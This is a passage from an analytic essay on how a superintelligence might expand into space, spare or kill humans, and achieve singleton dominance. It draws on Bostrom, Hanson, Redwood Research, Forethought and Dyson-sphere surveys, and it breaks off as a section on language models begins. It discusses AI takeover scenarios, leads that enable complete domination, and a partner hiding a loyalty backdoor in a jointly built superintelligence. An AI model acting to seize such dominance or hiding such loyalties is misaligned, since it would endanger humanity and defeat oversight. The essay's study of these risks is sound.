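| A distant inhabited star system | one star and its planets | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Earth, if this delays the launch by a month | a month's expansion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A distant inhabited galaxy | one galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The whole solar system, if the agent must first fly to the nearest star at half the speed of light | about 8.4 years' expansion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

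The month is one very rough estimate from an online discussion, for an agent that builds its collectors from Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids instead of the Earth. If it is roughly right, the agent would lose over a billion times as much from the delay as from giving up an entire star system. It would therefore give up much less by sparing a distant civilisation than by sparing the one that built it.

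All these shares are tiny, so even a slight preference could outweigh them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. One argument is that humans, the only intelligent species we know, devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures, so it would be surprising if AI systems were a million times less kind. Another is that an agent with many messy preferences has many chances to have a kind one, and acting on it would take so few resources that it would hardly slow the agent down in a competition.

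To see how little kindness an agent would need to spare some people, let s be the share of the universe it gives up by sparing them, and let w be the value it puts on their survival, where all the resources within reach are worth 1. The agent spares them if w is greater than s. With w at one trillionth, it would leave a distant star system alone even if that meant giving up a hundred million times the share shown in the table. To spare the Earth, it would wait about two days, but not a month. With w at one millionth, it would wait about 5,500 years. A barely kind agent might still avoid choosing between waiting and letting people die by freezing them and reviving them later, if it could do so quickly enough.

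Nate Soares, a co-author of the model with regions and cheap lunches, doubts that even this much kindness will be easy to give an AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he observes that horses are still around after the invention of the car because some people enjoy having them. For humans to survive for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than anything it could make from their atoms. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it human values in full.

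The two sides disagree mainly about what a superintelligence that cared slightly would care about. An agent that wants some happy minds to exist can replace eight billion people with minds that use less energy. An agent's concern protects existing people only if the agent cares about them in particular and about what they want. Even then, an agent that granted every wish could harm people who wished carelessly. Human kindness also involves more than granting wishes, since people who met a young alien species might prefer to teach it friendship instead of giving it whatever it asked for.

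Yudkowsky has a related argument about the $77 that Bernard Arnault would not give away. If Arnault gave $77 each to random projects, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them. There are far more possible projects than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing. Similarly, an agent with trillions of small, random preferences would be unlikely to have the one that saves us. But an AI that learned from human writing and human approval would not have random preferences, and its makers would be trying to make it kind.

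Small preferences could also do harm. An agent with a trillionth part of kindness might also have a trillionth part of spite, or might enjoy power over others. Because sparing people takes so few resources, such weak preferences could decide what happens to them, including whether they survive, and nobody can yet predict what those preferences will be. In a comment on Soares's post, one critic put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions nearer to 50% than to 99%, and complained that the post hadn't compared the quantities involved.

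Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists conditions in which a slightly kind AI might still let people die. It might make a mistake, or be poor at pursuing small sources of value. It might be so impatient that a short delay would be a large loss to it, although an impatient AI would also gain less from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal. Several AIs might also be in an industrial race that they cannot coordinate to slow down. Keeping humans alive could then take a substantial part of any one AI's resources, even if all of them together could easily spare what was needed.

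## What the arguments imply for a single dominant power

The competition argument and the maximising argument both predict expansion, but only the maximising argument applies once a singleton exists. The competition argument assumes a world of many powers. The inhabitants of such a world would have a reason to want a singleton, because a race for space may waste resources and favour agents that nobody would have chosen. The maximising argument doesn't require rivals, but it implies that any strong agent that has them also has a motive to become a singleton, since it cannot turn the stars they hold into structures it values. If it succeeded, competition would end, and the use of the reachable universe would depend on its aims.

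In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders.

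### What a singleton could prevent

In a 22 November message to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the race in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* is incompatible with a singleton, because it would be "globally wasteful". He added that the idea of a singleton doesn't settle which goal its efficiency serves. That weakens the claim a little, since a singleton that cared only about reaching distant galaxies quickly might burn a great deal of matter. But it would have no rivals, and so no reason to burn matter to arrive first.

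The earlier game of two players competing for a galaxy gives an idea of how much waste a singleton could avoid. If n equal players compete, and each player's odds of winning depend on the resources it uses raised to the power k, together they burn k(n − 1)/n of a galaxy. With k = 1, two players burn half a galaxy and a hundred players burn 99%. With k = 0.04, a hundred players burn only about 4%. The argument from waste is therefore very strong if k is near 1 and fairly weak if k is near 0.04, but physicists have not established the value of k.

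In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gave a second reason, which would apply even if the race wasted nothing. He imagined a society of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. To stay competitive, they buy more and more of their mental functions from specialised suppliers, starting with arithmetic and eventually including decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose ground. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery. Bostrom saw no good reason to assume that evolution would avoid these outcomes, though he did not predict either.

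People today are poor evidence against such scenarios. As Bostrom pointed out, anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, and most people don't. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas a population of uploads could double in days. Selection between the stars may have too few generations to work, but at one generation a day, software minds on a single planet would go through 3,300 generations in about nine years. Selection could therefore change what a civilisation wants before it launches its first probe.

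Bostrom considered two remedies. A society could try to stop ruthless competitors from arising. Copying minds accurately would not be enough to do this, because minds could also change by combining parts in new ways, and some people alive now would happily copy themselves without limit. Or a society could make ruthlessness less profitable, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own interests.

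Only a singleton could tax its most productive members for long, because a local power that did so would fall behind the powers that didn't. If the tax lowered its annual growth rate by half a percentage point, a rival that started at the same size would be twice as large after about 140 years.

The Eudaimonians, who postpone happy lives until the race for space is over, can compete without a single dominant power because that race ends. A race inside one economy may never end, so people who postponed what they valued might have to postpone it forever.

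A singleton also brings its own dangers. When a state fails today, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy its neighbours. None of this could happen if there were only one power. Bostrom thought that surveillance and control over minds might make a singleton permanently stable, which would be a disaster if it were a bad one. He still thought that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. His main historical evidence is the growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, although no state has ever ruled the whole world.

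### The dispute over the first power's lead

One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination. In 1997, the Extropians disagreed about whether the first power with mature nanotechnology would have such a lead.

John K Clark, a member of the list, expected progress to become so fast that a terrifying new weapon would look primitive a minute or two later. Bostrom replied on 31 August that faster progress would require new hardware, which takes time to build. But he added that if Clark were right, the first power would need a lead of only a few seconds to rule the universe. A real leader would be months ahead, so it could eliminate all its competitors.

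This conclusion is too hasty because Bostrom first argued that progress would be slower than Clark thought, and slower progress makes a lead of months less valuable. The table shows how much more capable the leader would be than a rival that follows the same path after a delay.

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 times | 2 times | 20 times |
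| Six months | 1.4 times | 64 times | 67 million times |

A six-month lead is minor in the first column and overwhelming in the last. But the advantage may be temporary, because the rival will reach the limits of technology six months after the leader does. The leader must use its advantage before the rival catches up.

Grant made his comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons in parody posts to the list, dated 1337 and 1937. He expected other groups to build defences while an aggressor was still developing its weapons. But he allowed that, unlike in the past, some group might already be strong enough to stop everyone else's research. That exception matters because a power that can stop its rivals' research doesn't need a long technical lead.

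Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days. He wrote that nuclear weapons could have done so too, but their owners held back. He also pointed out that nanotechnology reproduces, so everyone could have it. He concluded that "We'd be doomed" with more than a hundred nanotech powers, but that three or four might be about as stable as the nuclear powers, depending on how well a first strike would work.

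To take invented numbers, if each power has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a catastrophic war in any year, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years is about 18% with four powers and 99% with a hundred. Yudkowsky's reply therefore strengthens the case for a singleton, because it makes a first power's victory more plausible and implies that a world of many powers would be more dangerous.

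Feynman objected on engineering grounds. In his message of 27 August, he granted that an army facing nanomachines as strong as diamond would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship, but he thought engineers would have to reach diamond in stages. Living things already build with protein, which is about as strong as nylon. Protein machines could assemble something like Kevlar, which could assemble something like quartz, then sapphire and finally diamond, because it takes a stiff assembler to make a stiffer one. He expected that by the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience in fighting with weapons made of weaker materials.

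Bostrom suggested that the benefits of each stage would help its owner pull further ahead. Feynman answered that the next stage would require huge resources, which the leader could get only by selling products or making threats. Both are easy to see, so others would learn what was possible and hurry to catch up, as other firms did after Ford and other countries did after Britain built railways. He defended his estimate of thousands of genius-years for each stage by comparing it with software. The simplest self-reproducing organism seemed to need about a million bits of information, and the first software of that size he knew of, the operating system OS/360, had taken 5,000 person-years.

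But when Bostrom asked what would happen if superintelligence came first and quickly did a thousand years of design, Feynman wrote, "I entirely agree" that the stages would then pass almost instantly. This concession is the most important part of the exchange for a superintelligence, but he may have conceded too much. He had just argued that no simulation can replace testing, because reality always holds surprises. If each of his four steps needed fifty rounds of building and testing, and each round took a day, even a perfect designer would need 200 days, which is far less than he had expected but possibly long enough for rivals to notice.

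### Growth without conquest

A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same shares of the total. Davidson argues that machines able to do all human work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. His simplified model of such growth is

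Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The larger economy grows faster, so its share rises. The table follows a leader that starts with 60% of world output, with k set so that its output would become infinite in year 100.

| Year | Leader's output (start = 1) | Output of all others (start = 1) | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
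| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 99 | 100 | 2.9 | 98% |

No real economy can follow this formula to the end, so the result depends on how much the economy can grow before physical limits slow it down.

Trade among the other countries makes it harder for the leader to outgrow them. They then grow like one large economy, and the leader needs more than half of world output to grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

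Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, goes further, suggesting that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% of world output to 95%. On Assadi's figures, Britain went from about 1% to about 15%, so its output grew some 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%, which is enough to outgrow the rest in Davidson's model but well short of 95%.

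Davidson's most serious worry is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model. The American company OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Selling access to a model also lets buyers train their own models on its answers. Davidson expects that even if the United States leads, most manufacturing will happen abroad, where most workers and factories are. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

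RAND describes the same disagreement. On one view, rivals imitate and invest, so an early lead erodes and the only question is how fast. On the other, general-purpose AI could let a leader entrench itself permanently. Rivals copy models quickly today, which supports the first view but doesn't settle the matter, because technology leaks at the pace of human spies, engineers and customers. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* made this point, and thought that a head start of years, perhaps even months, could let even a small nation outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

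Davidson's obstacle would also be smaller for a superintelligence acting alone. A country leaks technology partly because its companies compete to sell to foreigners, and its government would have to stop them even though this would slow its own growth somewhat. A single agent has no such companies and can decide not to sell. It also avoids a problem that Davidson raises for coalitions. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, so partners who foresee this may refuse to join. But while a superintelligence still depends on people for chips and machines, it must trade with them and reveal some of what it can do.

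Control of space could make one power's lead permanent. The Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that whoever controls the rest will have by far the largest economy. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it could take only its proportional share, he argues, space would make existing dominance permanent but would not create it.

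The leading power on Earth might also not be the first to build in space. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggested that a much weaker power could overtake it by starting to build a swarm of solar collectors earlier. If the number of collectors doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year head start. To keep its lead, the stronger power would have to notice and respond in time.

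### Merger as a second route

Rivals could also form a singleton by agreement. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom imagined a general war for resources in which agents can commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Rival coalitions would then bid for the support of uncommitted agents. After one coalition won, its members could not change sides, so even the weaker ones would be safe. Such an alliance would in effect be a singleton, and Bostrom thought it better to form one without fighting the war first.

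For two maximisers that value every star equally, a merger and a treaty could divide the universe in the same way. The merger adds an agency that enforces the division, so neither partner has to watch the other or spend resources on a race. But the partners must be able to trust it. Assadi mentions proposals for "treaty bots", machines that rivals design together to enforce their agreements, and gives an example of what could go wrong.

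In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The code had to look legitimate to expert judges but secretly pass fake warheads as real, so that a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program altered the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed the test. A partner could similarly hide a loyalty to itself in a jointly built superintelligence. Superintelligences would be better at both finding and hiding such tricks.

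Human governments might merge more gradually. International bodies mostly lack the power to use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it believes are building weapons. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might produce something stronger.

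Assadi warns against looking only at existing institutions. Someone asking in the year 600 which state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. Advanced agents may also come to have the same values, in which case they could act as a singleton without negotiating to form one.

### Control across light years

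To remain a singleton, a power that expands must keep control of its colonists, but on Hanson's account distant colonists who move fast enough escape central control. Hanson gave a further reason for this in March 1998, when he and Wei Dai, another list member, discussed enforcing property rights in space. In his model, colonists at the front already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so pursuers who go faster will lose more seeds than they replace. If the pursuers lose half their number in each generation, a chase that lasts ten generations must start with about a thousand times as many seeds as it ends with. The two agreed that any enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

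This argument assumes that the colonists differ. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson accepts that a strong central government could control how they spread if it kept their personalities nearly identical for a million years. Each colonist would have to prevent wider variation in its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self.

Bostrom had proposed a similar arrangement in a footnote to his 2004 paper. The singleton would give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require colonists to give their offspring the same desire, and another would require tighter checks as technology improved. A singleton could also postpone settlement until it had the necessary technology. Even a million-year delay would lose it only about 0.02% of the reachable volume. A power with rivals could not safely wait, because they might start settling first.

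Accurate copying is the easier part. Storing seven copies and taking the majority value for each bit, as in the earlier example, would still leave a huge number of faulty probes among 10²⁰ stars. With fifteen copies and the same assumptions, the chance that any of the 10²⁰ probes has a wrong bit falls to about one in 200,000.

Preventing changes that come from learning is harder. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The authors call a feature of the future locked in when it was uncertain before a certain time and is much less uncertain afterwards. They accept that an AI might store its values as people seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions, so that experience could change them. They suggest several safeguards:

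- For any important decision, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original mind and tells it only what it needs to know.
- Many copies with slightly different histories vote, which cancels out random changes.
- Minds that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, with tools for reading their thoughts.
- If some line of reasoning seems likely to change the institution's values, it forbids that reasoning, even if this means an end to progress in philosophy.

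These safeguards partly answer Hanson, because a probe can carry the original mind and doesn't have to wait for orders from home. They work best when failures are independent. If each of eleven copies has a 1% chance of changing its values, the chance that six or more do so is about one in two billion. But if one persuasive argument would convert all eleven, the vote gives no protection. Banning such arguments might keep the values stable, but could leave the institution unprepared for something its founders never imagined.

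Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. They assume an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up, or that already has uncontested dominance, and they make an exception for powerful aliens. An earlier blog post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists lock-in, which then had no in-depth technical report supporting it, among the weakest parts of its author's own case.

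History doesn't show whether a superintelligence could stay dominant. Rome and the British Empire dominated large parts of their worlds and later broke up, but they depended on people who had their own ambitions and who died and had to be replaced. A superintelligence might avoid both problems.

Whether a few rebels could break up a singleton would depend on where they were. A colony that rebelled far behind the front would find every nearby star taken, and good defences would protect the colony and its neighbours from each other. A rebel at the front could head into empty space and start Hanson's race. A singleton can reduce this danger by launching probes directly at every reachable galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg describe, which leaves little empty space for a rebel to claim. A singleton that wants to stay single therefore has a reason to expand early and fast once it trusts its probes,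 even if it has little use for the matter.

Lock-in can also make a singleton impossible. In an example from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, and nobody can ever coordinate them again.

### Whether humanity would choose its future

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is an example. Early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone deciding that humanity should.

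Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are useful in competition but harmful in the long run. Independent powers could agree to avoid such practices, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did when they divided their waters into numbered spots and took turns. Or defence could become so strong that a society could ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands were protected in this way until farmers could cross the ocean to reach them.

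If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Setting each term to one half gives 12.5%. For equal terms to give less than 1%, each must be under about 22%. Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. The arithmetic alone requires less confidence than that, since a chance of about 78% for each safeguard would be enough. But the later terms are conditional on earlier safeguards failing. A world that has failed to form a government has probably found cooperation hard, so one should be less confident that its members will coordinate in some other way.

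Even without a singleton, strong defence between the stars could also prevent an evolutionary future, but it protects only what a society already holds. A group that stayed at home could keep its way of life, but nearly all the rest of the universe could still go to whoever spread fastest.

Assadi doesn't recommend hurrying towards a world government, because it would increase the risk of a global tyranny with no outside competitor to expose or outlast it. Assadi suggests that agreements between independent powers may be more promising. A singleton could also end competition without giving people any choice. If a superintelligence with arbitrary aims took control, its aims rather than selection would determine the future, and the result might be one that almost no human would have chosen.

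## What the sky and present AI systems can tell us

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, but two kinds of evidence might indicate what one would do. If any have arisen elsewhere, their engineering might be visible from Earth. Researchers can also put present AI systems into small artificial worlds and watch whether they share, hoard or attack.

### What each argument predicts

Hanson expected his racing colonists to leave the regions they passed through looking almost untouched. The few stragglers would be in too much of a hurry to send messages or build large structures, so a lone system like ours could sit within such a region. There might still be traces. The oases that support the fastest growth should be missing, perhaps replaced by debris, and at some distance we should see a wall of colonisation still in progress. Hanson saw no reason for the colonists to hide.

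A maximiser would make the sky look very different. Starlight that escapes into space is unused energy, so a maximiser should either capture it or stop the stars from burning to save their fuel. If a galaxy still shines normally, no maximiser has finished doing this there.

An agent with satiable goals might be content with a few star systems, which we could easily miss among the hundred billion or so stars of a large galaxy. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), like Newman and Sagan, explains why we see no sign of aliens by arguing that exponential growth cannot last.

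Machines might also expand without using much energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of galaxy-wide energy use does not rule this out, and recommends looking for faint signals and for nearby artefacts, for example in images of the Moon. A maximiser would have little reason to stay so quiet for long, because it would waste nearly all the energy around it, but it might stay quiet if it feared a stronger power.

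### Searches for waste heat

If collectors around a star absorb a fraction γ of its light and don't store the energy, they must give off the same amount as heat. From far away, the star then looks 1 − γ times as bright, and the absorbed power appears as an infrared glow. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed searching for this glow in 1960.

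The collectors' glow peaks at a wavelength of about 2,900 micrometres divided by their temperature in kelvin, which gives 10 micrometres at 300 K (roughly room temperature) and 29 micrometres at 100 K. The WISE space telescope mapped the sky at 12 and 22 micrometres, so it suits a search for collectors in this temperature range.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* applied the idea to whole galaxies. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), the survey covered 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation uses more than 85% of the starlight. Only a small subset could contain a civilisation that uses more than half. If the survey would have detected every galaxy above the 85% threshold, the true share of such galaxies is probably below about 3 in 100,000.

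This result is stronger evidence against maximisers than against other civilisations. A civilisation could settle a galaxy in perhaps 1 to 100 million years, while the thin disc of our own galaxy is about 10 billion years old. We are therefore very unlikely to see a maximiser partway through settling a galaxy, and a galaxy it had finished settling should stand out.

A maximiser could escape notice by running cold, however. A collector's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the star, so a swarm of collectors at 30 K needs 100 times the radius of one at 300 K, and 10,000 times the area. The colder swarm's glow would peak near 100 micrometres, far outside the range of WISE. A maximiser that put out its stars to save fuel would give off hardly any heat, and a survey for bright infrared galaxies would miss it.

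Searches of single stars can detect much smaller projects. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined WISE data with two other surveys for about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years). They calculated how each of 265 ordinary stars would look if surrounded by collectors of various temperatures and sizes, which gave 220,745 models. They compared every remaining star with these models and removed those that had a likelier natural explanation.

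| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Stars within 300 parsecs | about 5 million |
| WISE detects them at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a model to within 0.2 magnitudes | 11,243 |
| An image classifier finds no surrounding nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or other known causes | 5,137 |
| Infrared signal clearly above the noise | 368 |
| Survives inspection by eye | 7 |

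Of the 361 stars that failed the last step, 328 had another object blended into the infrared image. WISE has a resolution of only 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it can easily merge a star with a distant galaxy behind it. This was already a reason to suspect blending in the seven stars that passed. All seven are M-dwarfs, which are small, dim stars.

Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, matched three of the seven candidates to radio sources. They suspected that these sources were galaxies full of hot dust, which are faint in visible light but bright at the wavelengths where a Dyson sphere would glow. They put the density of such galaxies at 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond. At that density, about 3,500 of the 5 million stars would have one within 5 arcseconds by chance. Even if the filters removed all but one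 in 500 of these, seven would be left.

The same astronomers then studied the radio source near candidate G at much higher resolution in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025). They found that it was the active core of a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other six candidates in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They calculated where each star was when WISE observed it in 2010, and measured whether the infrared light came from that position or slightly to one side. They also searched deeper images for faint neighbours.

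| Candidate | Starlight the collectors would absorb | Evidence for a background source, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | suggestive |
| B | 6% | strong |
| C | 14% | strong |
| D | 16% | none obvious |
| E | 8% | marginal |
| F | 3% | marginal |
| G | 13% | confirmed |

They also examined three later candidates, and found marginal evidence for two and nothing obvious for the third, I. A galaxy almost exactly behind a star would show no measurable offset, so D and I may well have the same explanation as G. If collectors do surround D, they let 84% of its light escape, which would fit an agent with modest needs or an unfinished project.

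Project Hephaistos was also looking for partial spheres. A complete sphere would hide its star from the optical survey that supplied the list, so this search could miss the case that a maximiser would produce. An earlier study by the project, of more than 100 million stars, found that in the best-constrained case at most about one star in 100,000 could have a partial sphere, and the true figure may be zero.

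### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that expanding civilisations may be common even though we see none, because they may move so fast that we would rarely see them before they arrived. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it, and prevents new ones from arising inside its territory. They estimate each of their model's three parameters from something we can observe.

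**The power n** describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. If evolution must pass through n hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable, the chance of completing them all by time T grows as Tⁿ. With n = 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On the few planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. If Earth has passed e hard steps in a window of 5.4 billion years, the average gap should be 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Complex life on Earth has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests e ≈ 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests e ≈ 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as a middle estimate for large volumes of space, with a plausible range from 3 to 12.

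**The birth rate** of grabby civilisations is estimated from today's date. Humanity might found one within the next ten million years, so the model treats the present as a typical time for one to begin. The estimate works even if we never expand.

We can estimate **the expansion speed** s from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. If a civilisation started at a given moment in the past, we could see it only if it was close enough for its light to have reached us by now. Expanding at speed s, it would already have arrived here from a fraction (s/c)³ of the places that close, where c is the speed of light. That fraction is 12.5% at half the speed of light, 42% at three-quarters and 97% at 99%. Slow expanders should therefore usually be visible, and their territories would look larger than the full Moon. Very fast expanders would usually have already taken the planet of anyone close enough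 to see them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with the empty sky, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that "loud" civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's figure of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, neighbouring civilisations would originate very roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

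The main evidence that grabby civilisations exist is that humans seem to have appeared early. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer, and the power law strongly favours late arrivals. Unless its exponent n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival, because others can arise only in space that hasn't yet been filled. But if planets around small, long-lived stars can hardly ever support advanced life, we aren't especially early and this evidence disappears. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection requires ruling out those stars almost entirely, which assumes that advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth.

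The model assumes expansion and doesn't explain it. Hanson and colleagues defend the assumption with an appeal to selection over repeated episodes of colonisation, in which "individual motives are mostly irrelevant". A maximiser would fit the definition of grabby even without selection.

Hanson and colleagues assume that settled territory looks different, which is harder to reconcile with Hanson's 1998 paper, in which settled regions could pass for wilderness. If the 1998 paper was right, we could already be looking at many such regions, and we could learn very little from the empty sky about how fast civilisations expand. Hanson and colleagues allow for subtle changes that nobody has noticed, and suggest that astronomers might then find long circular arcs on the sky where territories end.

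### Whether anybody else is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord explain the silence more simply by suggesting that there may be nobody to see. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as how fast stars form, the share of planets where life begins and how long a civilisation lasts. Using a single best guess for each factor often gives a large number, which makes the silence look mysterious.

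Using a single estimate for each factor can make an empty galaxy seem far too unlikely. As a toy example, suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

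For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues treat the rate at which life begins as uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Before considering the silence, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then update on four different observations:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
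|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The figure in the last row is so high because one lasting wave of settlers would have been enough to reach us. It therefore depends on assumptions about whether civilisations settle other stars. In the row above it, Sandberg and colleagues assume an even chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible at all, and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. They did not infer either number from observations of the sky.

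Seeing no signs of other civilisations mainly lowers the estimated chance that life begins. The median for that chance drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation at most halves. The first estimate changes more because it is the most uncertain, so the silence mainly suggests that life is rare. Sandberg and colleagues note that this could change if the share of civilisations that become detectable were as uncertain as the origin of life. Someone who has no idea what superintelligences want might think it is that uncertain.

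### What silence says about motives

Suppose M other civilisations are near enough and old enough for us to see their work, and each has a chance q of visibly filling its surroundings. The chance that we see nothing is then about e^(−qM), so seeing nothing limits only the product qM. If M is 1,000, this makes any q above 0.3% unlikely, but if M is zero, we would see nothing whatever q was.

Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that all advanced civilisations expand visibly and that none do, with a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If none expand, we are certain to see no sign of them. If all expand and we would see every one of them, the chance of seeing nothing is 38%. Seeing nothing should therefore lower this person's confidence in expansion from 50% to about 28%. That shift is meaningful, but it is close to the largest these assumptions allow, because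 many expanders would be too young or too fast for us to see.

Finding a quiet civilisation nearby would be much more informative. On the middle estimates of Hanson and colleagues, we should expect our galaxy to have ever contained even one quiet civilisation only if fewer than one in 10,000 becomes grabby. For us to expect one to be active now, assuming each lasts a million years, fewer than one in 10 million must become grabby. Clear evidence of past alien engineering on the Moon would therefore be a good reason to think that civilisations very rarely expand, whether because they don't want to or because they die first.

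We can't tell from the sky why a civilisation would expand, since one that fears its rivals could fill a galaxy just as a maximiser would. Observations so far provide even less evidence about conquest. The grabby model does not depend on whether two expanding civilisations fight or keep a peaceful border when they meet. We also can't infer much from the fact that nobody has conquered the Earth, since we would probably not be here if they had.

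### Language models in competition

Researchers can at least vary the conditions in experiments with AI systems. These systems are language models, programs that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions.

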